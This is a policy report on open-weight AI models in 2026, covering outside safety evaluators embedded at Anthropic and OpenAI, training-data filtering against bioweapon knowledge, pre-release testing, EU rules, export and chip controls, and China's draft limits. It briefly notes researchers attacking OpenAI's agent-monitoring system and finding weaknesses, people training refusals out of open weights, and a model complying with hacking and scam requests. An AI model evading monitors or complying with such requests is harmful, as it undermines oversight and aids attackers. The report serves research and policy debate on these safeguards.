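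METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has the best terms. It can object publicly to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, published by NDTV. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

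#### Who chooses them

The companies choose their own evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to own no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But the first evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but it has an obvious reason to keep a business partner happy. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

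On 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Goodfire is an interpretability company whose findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work, though he considered all four good choices.

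Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but they could keep out a well-qualified critic. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace.

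#### What they can see and say

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

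The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter most. One of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so Transluce could study a similar model and be unable to tell the public what it found. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is better than giving them only to the managers responsible. It can also publish a list of the access requests OpenAI refused.

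Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that a safety argument is weak, because nobody can exploit that finding and the public may want to know about it before the next release.

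#### What they have delivered

Outside reviewers have already published criticism. In May 2026, before the pledges, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI systems doing AI research and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. This was partly because Anthropic relied on a survey with a small sample, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report that autumn.

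The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much time matters. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days at OpenAI's offices in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but this criticism rests on the investigators' own report.)

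The OpenAI pilots had produced no reports by late November, and Transluce was due to start in early December. Even if they go well, they will let at most a few dozen people study particular questions more closely. By Biderman's count, EleutherAI's early models reached hundreds of researchers, who didn't need the developer's approval for their questions or conclusions.

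## What governments and developers can still restrict

Developers and governments can still act at four points to keep a dangerous ability from spreading. A developer can control what its model learns and whether the weights become public. Evaluators inside the company can criticise its plans, but they cannot stop it from publishing the weights. Governments can regulate the firms that host a model and the people who use it, and they can control who buys the chips that train and run it.

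### What the model learns

Most developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests only near the end of its training. The dangerous information it learned earlier is still in the weights, and anyone who has them can train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered to disable their safeguards. A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training text so that the model never learns it.

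In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data to remove knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon. A list of specialist terms flagged documents that might be a problem. A small language model trained for the job read only those documents and decided which to remove, so the filter needed less than 1 per cent of the computing used in training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, some with the filter and some without it, and compared them.

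The filtered models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice test of the dangerous knowledge, but they did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on biological-threat texts. The models still resisted after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after the original training could withstand. That is a lot of specialised text for an amateur to collect, though only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training data.

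When the researchers supplied dangerous information with the question, as a search tool would, the filtered models could still use it. Filtering therefore helps most when the material is hard to find or the user would not recognise it.

It is also unclear how well the method works on larger models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the study, and Casper and colleagues do not know whether larger models need stricter filters. A capable model might work out a missing fact from harmless ones. Casper and colleagues also cite a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective, and suspect that the results depend heavily on how a developer does the filtering. Few developers disclose how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare the results.

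The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, which would matter to a company selling its model to biologists. Filtering seems to work best when a developer can remove a whole field of science. It works poorly on tendencies such as rudeness, and it is hard to see how it could work for hacking, because defenders need the same knowledge of software flaws as attackers. The method therefore looks promising for biology but offers little help with the cyberattacks that open-weight models can already assist.

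### Testing before publication

Once a model exists, the developer can next limit harm when deciding whether to publish it. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which how much the developer gives out depends on the results of a risk assessment. Tse and colleagues add that developers should set a stricter limit for open weights than for a hosted model. Suppose a model would help 100 attackers a year, and a provider that monitors its customers would catch 90 of them. The hosted model would then help 10 attackers and the published one 100, even though both get the same score on a test of dangerous abilities.

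The test also has to reflect what people will do with the weights. Casper and colleagues want evaluators to attack a model's safeguards and train it further before they measure what it can do, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. Even a good test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, or one that appears later when someone connects the model to better tools.

In 2026, American policy left open-weight models out of pre-release government testing. In June, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August, the White House showed the leading companies a framework for these tests, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The framework asks developers to voluntarily submit closed American models with the most advanced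 hacking abilities. American open-weight models are exempt for now, though the government might include them if their abilities jump. The framework does not cover Chinese models.

This seems backwards, since a closed developer can repair its model after release and an open-weight developer can't. The exemption is easier to defend if open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, because the government will usually have tested a closed model with similar abilities first. But officials would then only know what was coming, and would still have no agreed way to delay it.

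### Where Europe's exemption ends

The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models but imposes lighter duties on some of them. Its rules for general-purpose models, which include large language models, began to apply in August 2025.

| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Model under an open-source licence | Either kind, if it poses "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
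| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, describe the model's design, and use a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model. The Act doesn't require publishing the training data, so its definition of open source is looser than the Open Source Initiative's. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that require a separate commercial agreement from some users or set limits based on scale. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires such an agreement from large hosting firms, so K3 would probably not qualify.

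The exemption also does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The largest Chinese models took about twice that many, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Their developers would therefore have to meet the full set of duties in Europe whether or not they published the weights.

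The European Commission can fine a developer and demand that it withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. These enforcement powers began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether a Chinese developer will change a release to satisfy the Commission.

### Hosts and customers

A government can act much faster against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner, even one living in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The halt lasted two weeks, then the government allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 (Kitson,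 2026, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*).

The order shows how much control a closed model gives a government as well as its developer. The order also cut off American customers who had no part in the problem. A similar order about Kimi K3 could restrict Moonshot's American hosts, but not the copies on other people's machines. Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if officials apply them at the right points.

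Governments can still restrict use of the largest models through the companies that host them, because few people own machines that can run such models. A host can check who its customers are and screen their requests, even when the model refuses nothing. This would make a difference with some Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in CAISI's tests, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. But a criminal can rent computers in a country that doesn't require these checks, and a small model can run on a laptop without a host.

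Most of the American proposals about hosts and customers in 2026 were instead meant to stop American companies from depending on Chinese models. In July, officials were considering restrictions on government purchases and security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A year earlier, the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would require Americans to get a licence to use their technology. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that no Chinese open-weight developer had been put on the list for distillation by October.

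By 18 November the administration was discussing a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in the Hindustan Times. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. It told Reuters that it ran only a few Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep its data separate.

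A disclosure rule might embarrass Airbnb into switching to an American model, but it would not stop misuse, since a hacker has no reason to obey it. A complete ban on business use would not stop misuse either, although it could reduce Chinese developers' income and perhaps their incentive to keep publishing.

### The July letter

The talk of a ban led to July's open letter, which had 25 signatories when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, first shared it, according to Fortune (2026). The full list includes EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, as well as Amazon and Google, which rent out computers for running open models.

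OpenAI's signature was more surprising. Two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as jointly opposing open models. OpenAI signed that weekend. Such a quick change suggests that the letter's wording was broad enough for people who disagreed about a lot to sign it.

The Microsoft letter argues that keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe, because attackers can break into it, it can fail in ways outsiders don't see, and a country that relies on a few such models is vulnerable if one fails. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The signatories ask the government to fund computing for start-ups and shared training data and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask it to treat distillation as a normal technique and to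 address unlawful copying of closed models through narrower laws.

Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression. He thought a ban on Chinese models would not address this threat, because it does not depend on whether American businesses use that government's models or whether anyone can download them.

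Amodei was also worried about cyber and biological attacks, and about models that do not do what their developers intend. He proposed compulsory safety tests, tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

#### Where they disagree

Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its claims about wider access, competition and control for customers. He objected to its claim about defenders because of biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years to organise even in the best case, The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports.

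The letter's argument about defence concerns hacking, so both sides could be right about their own example. Hugging Face did need an open-weight model to investigate the July attack, but downloading the model that helped design a new virus wouldn't enable a hospital to respond to it.

The letter's signatories and Amodei also disagree about when the government should act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei's tests would take place before any harm had happened. Waiting for evidence avoids rules based on dangers that never appear, and it is sensible when mistakes can be corrected. But once weights are published, the evidence may come too late to act on. A supporter of the letter could answer that the same worry would have justified withholding GPT-2 permanently, and little harm came of that model.

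#### Anthropic's motives

Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. One was Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic’s Amodei defends open-weight stance following critique from Palantir’s Karp*). Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese open-model start-up, wrote that the names missing from the letter were far more interesting than those on it. Another critic, quoted by The Next Web, said open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy". David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had already warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out smaller rivals.

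Anthropic would gain if customers had fewer cheap alternatives. Compulsory tests could also take up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of Anthropic's, depending on where the threshold lies. But OpenAI and Google signed the letter despite having the same business model as Anthropic, so the business model alone doesn't explain Anthropic's position. The letter's backers, including Nvidia, have interests too. We can't tell from any of these interests whether biology favours the attacker, the part of Amodei's argument that matters most for a rule about publication.

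### Who gets the chips

Chip controls act earliest, since a developer without enough computing power cannot train a leading model. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. It allows some sales of an older Nvidia chip, the H200, to approved Chinese buyers with a 25 per cent surcharge, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*. In July, an American official described the quantity as trivial.

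To see what such a control can achieve, suppose that the leading developer has r times as much computing as a follower, and that both use equally good methods. Suppose also that chips and methods together let the leader do the equivalent of G times as much training every year. The follower is then

t = ln(r) / ln(G)

years behind. If computing grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, G is about 15. A control that cuts the follower's computing to a quarter increases r fourfold and adds ln(4)/ln(15), or about six months, to the lag.

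Chinese developers seem to be short of computing power. Their largest training runs up to October 2026 used about as much as GPT-4's and roughly a twenty-fourth as much as Grok 4's, by an uncertain estimate. If methods were equal, the formula would put them about 14 months behind. The measured lag is closer to six or eight months, so they have made up much of the difference in other ways.

CNAS lists smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation among the ways Chinese developers have advanced despite chip restrictions. More efficient training probably also helped them. Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but cannot put them ahead.

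There is no good evidence that the controls made the lag longer. The lag has shown no clear trend, and critics such as Just Security point out that Chinese firms kept releasing better models despite the restrictions. The controls may still have had an effect, because the lag might have disappeared without them. Measuring that effect would require knowing how many chips Chinese developers would have bought without the controls and how they would have used them.

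The controls may even have encouraged Chinese developers to publish. A company with few chips can't serve many customers itself, so it has less to lose by letting others run its model. The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank, describes Beijing's support for open weights as partly a hedge against American limits on computing.

On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to close one of the gaps by requiring data centres outside China that serve companies in countries including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify who is actually using the chips, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The rule also requires more licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American agencies were investigating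 possible violations by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

If the rule works, it should slow the next generation of Chinese models. It can do little about those already published, which people can run on chips they own or rent elsewhere. It would also restrict all Chinese AI, open or closed, so it is too broad for anyone concerned only about models that the public can download.

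### China's draft controls

The Chinese government was also considering limits. In July the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them in AI.

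In ChinaTalk's reading, a company would need a licence to export the weights and private technical details of a model that crosses any one of these lines:

- 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training;
- 2 trillion weights;
- a place in the world's top ten on a major ranking of performance, usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things.

No released Chinese model had reached the computing limit by 20 October, but four had crossed the size limit, including Kimi K3. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft doesn't name the rankings and they often differ. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the size and ranking limits apply only to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Under that reading, a developer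 that didn't train on such data would avoid both limits.

The draft would also prohibit some exports, including the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The ministry says it does not want to end open release. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the controls would not cover technology that is already public, and that developers of open-source AI would get automatic licences once they registered. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) says that selling access through an API or an app would need no licence. Putting a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, which could affect the American cloud companies that host Chinese models.

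The draft would let officials stop a particular model without banning open weights altogether. They could approve most releases automatically and refuse one that seemed too good at writing malicious code, a danger the ministry mentioned. A closed model sold through an API would face less paperwork than one released for download. The American framework does the opposite, testing closed models and leaving American open ones alone.

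The list was still a draft when the comment period ended on 15 November, but the requirement that exporters register any transfer of the listed technologies took effect immediately. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which, according to ChinaTalk, may refer to publishing weights. ChinaTalk also noted that companies have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

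It is hard to predict how strictly Beijing will use these powers. Webster wrote in August that people had been expecting a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, but that open releases had continued. After the draft appeared, Moonshot kept publishing its models, while Alibaba held back its new flagship.

### Lessons from encryption software

Governments have tried before to stop software from crossing borders. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption, which makes messages unreadable to anyone but the intended reader, as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. Netscape therefore offered a version of its web browser with 40-bit keys to foreigners and one with 128-bit keys to Americans. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and every extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the 40-bit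 keys in about eight days, mostly using idle computers.

US export controls did not keep strong encryption inside the country. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, because the rules did not treat books as munitions, and volunteers abroad later scanned a printed version back into a computer. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

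Published weights are like PGP in that anyone can copy them and no government can collect the copies. The encryption rules also mainly affected companies that obeyed the law, as a ban on Chinese models would. Foreigners could write their own encryption software, so American rules alone could not determine what the rest of the world used.

The comparison with PGP is much weaker for an unpublished leading model. One skilled programmer could write PGP from published mathematics and run it on an ordinary computer. Training a leading model costs far more and requires chips that few companies make, so a government has far fewer developers to watch and a real chance of delaying them. Encryption also mostly protected its users. The police lost some ability to read messages, but PGP could not help anyone make a virus. The comparison fits a small image model on a laptop best, Kimi K3 less well, and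 a model still on its developer's servers least.

### Are weights a form of speech?

The encryption dispute also raised the legal question of whether code is protected speech, which now affects weights. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program and sued when the government required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that his code was speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The panel objected that officials had too much freedom to refuse licences and that applicants had no quick way to challenge refusals in court. But the court withdrew the decision so that more judges could hear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but did not decide whether the export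 rules were lawful.

Weights may not get the same protection as source code. Programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to each other, whereas a training program produces weights, which nobody can read as text. The argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them to share scientific results, and others study them to learn how models work. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear how the courts would decide, but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections.

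In American law, such protections usually mean clear standards, a short deadline for the official's decision and a prompt hearing before a judge. A licensing system with these features could still stop a dangerous release, but officials would have to show why the model was dangerous. The August framework avoids the problem because it is voluntary and excludes open weights. Chip controls avoid it too, since they restrict the sale of hardware. Neither the First Amendment nor an American law on publication would apply to a developer in China.

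### One country or all the main suppliers

The public gets whichever open-weight model is best, so the lag depends on the most advanced supplier still willing to publish. If the best open models from the United States, China and everywhere else trail the leading closed model by L₁, L₂ and L₃ months, the lag is

L = min(L₁, L₂, L₃).

The table works this out with invented lags of 10 months for American open models, 6 for Chinese ones and 18 for the rest.

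| Who stops publishing | Best open model still appearing | Lag | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Chinese | 6 months | None |
| The United States | Chinese | 6 months | None |
| China | American | 10 months | 4 months |
| Both | From another country | 18 months | 12 months |

In this example, an American restriction alone gains no time, a Chinese one alone gains four months, and the two together gain a year. The example assumes that the lags are fixed, but developers elsewhere might fall further behind without American and Chinese weights to build on, or new developers might start publishing weights because they had less competition.

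A government that considers only its own restriction will therefore underestimate what a joint one could do. EleutherAI faced the same problem among research groups when it judged its own restraint futile. Agreement should be easier among governments, because there are far fewer relevant countries than capable laboratories. Checking compliance would be harder, because each government would have to trust that the others were not secretly allowing exceptions.

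Neither government seemed close to such an agreement in November 2026. Washington had left American open-weight models out of its tests, and Beijing was promising automatic licences for open-source work. Both also have a reason not to be the first to stop releasing open models. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how wide use of Chinese open models helps their developers improve them, which attracts more users. Many of those users would look for an American model if China stopped publishing, and even more people would settle on Chinese models if the United States stopped.
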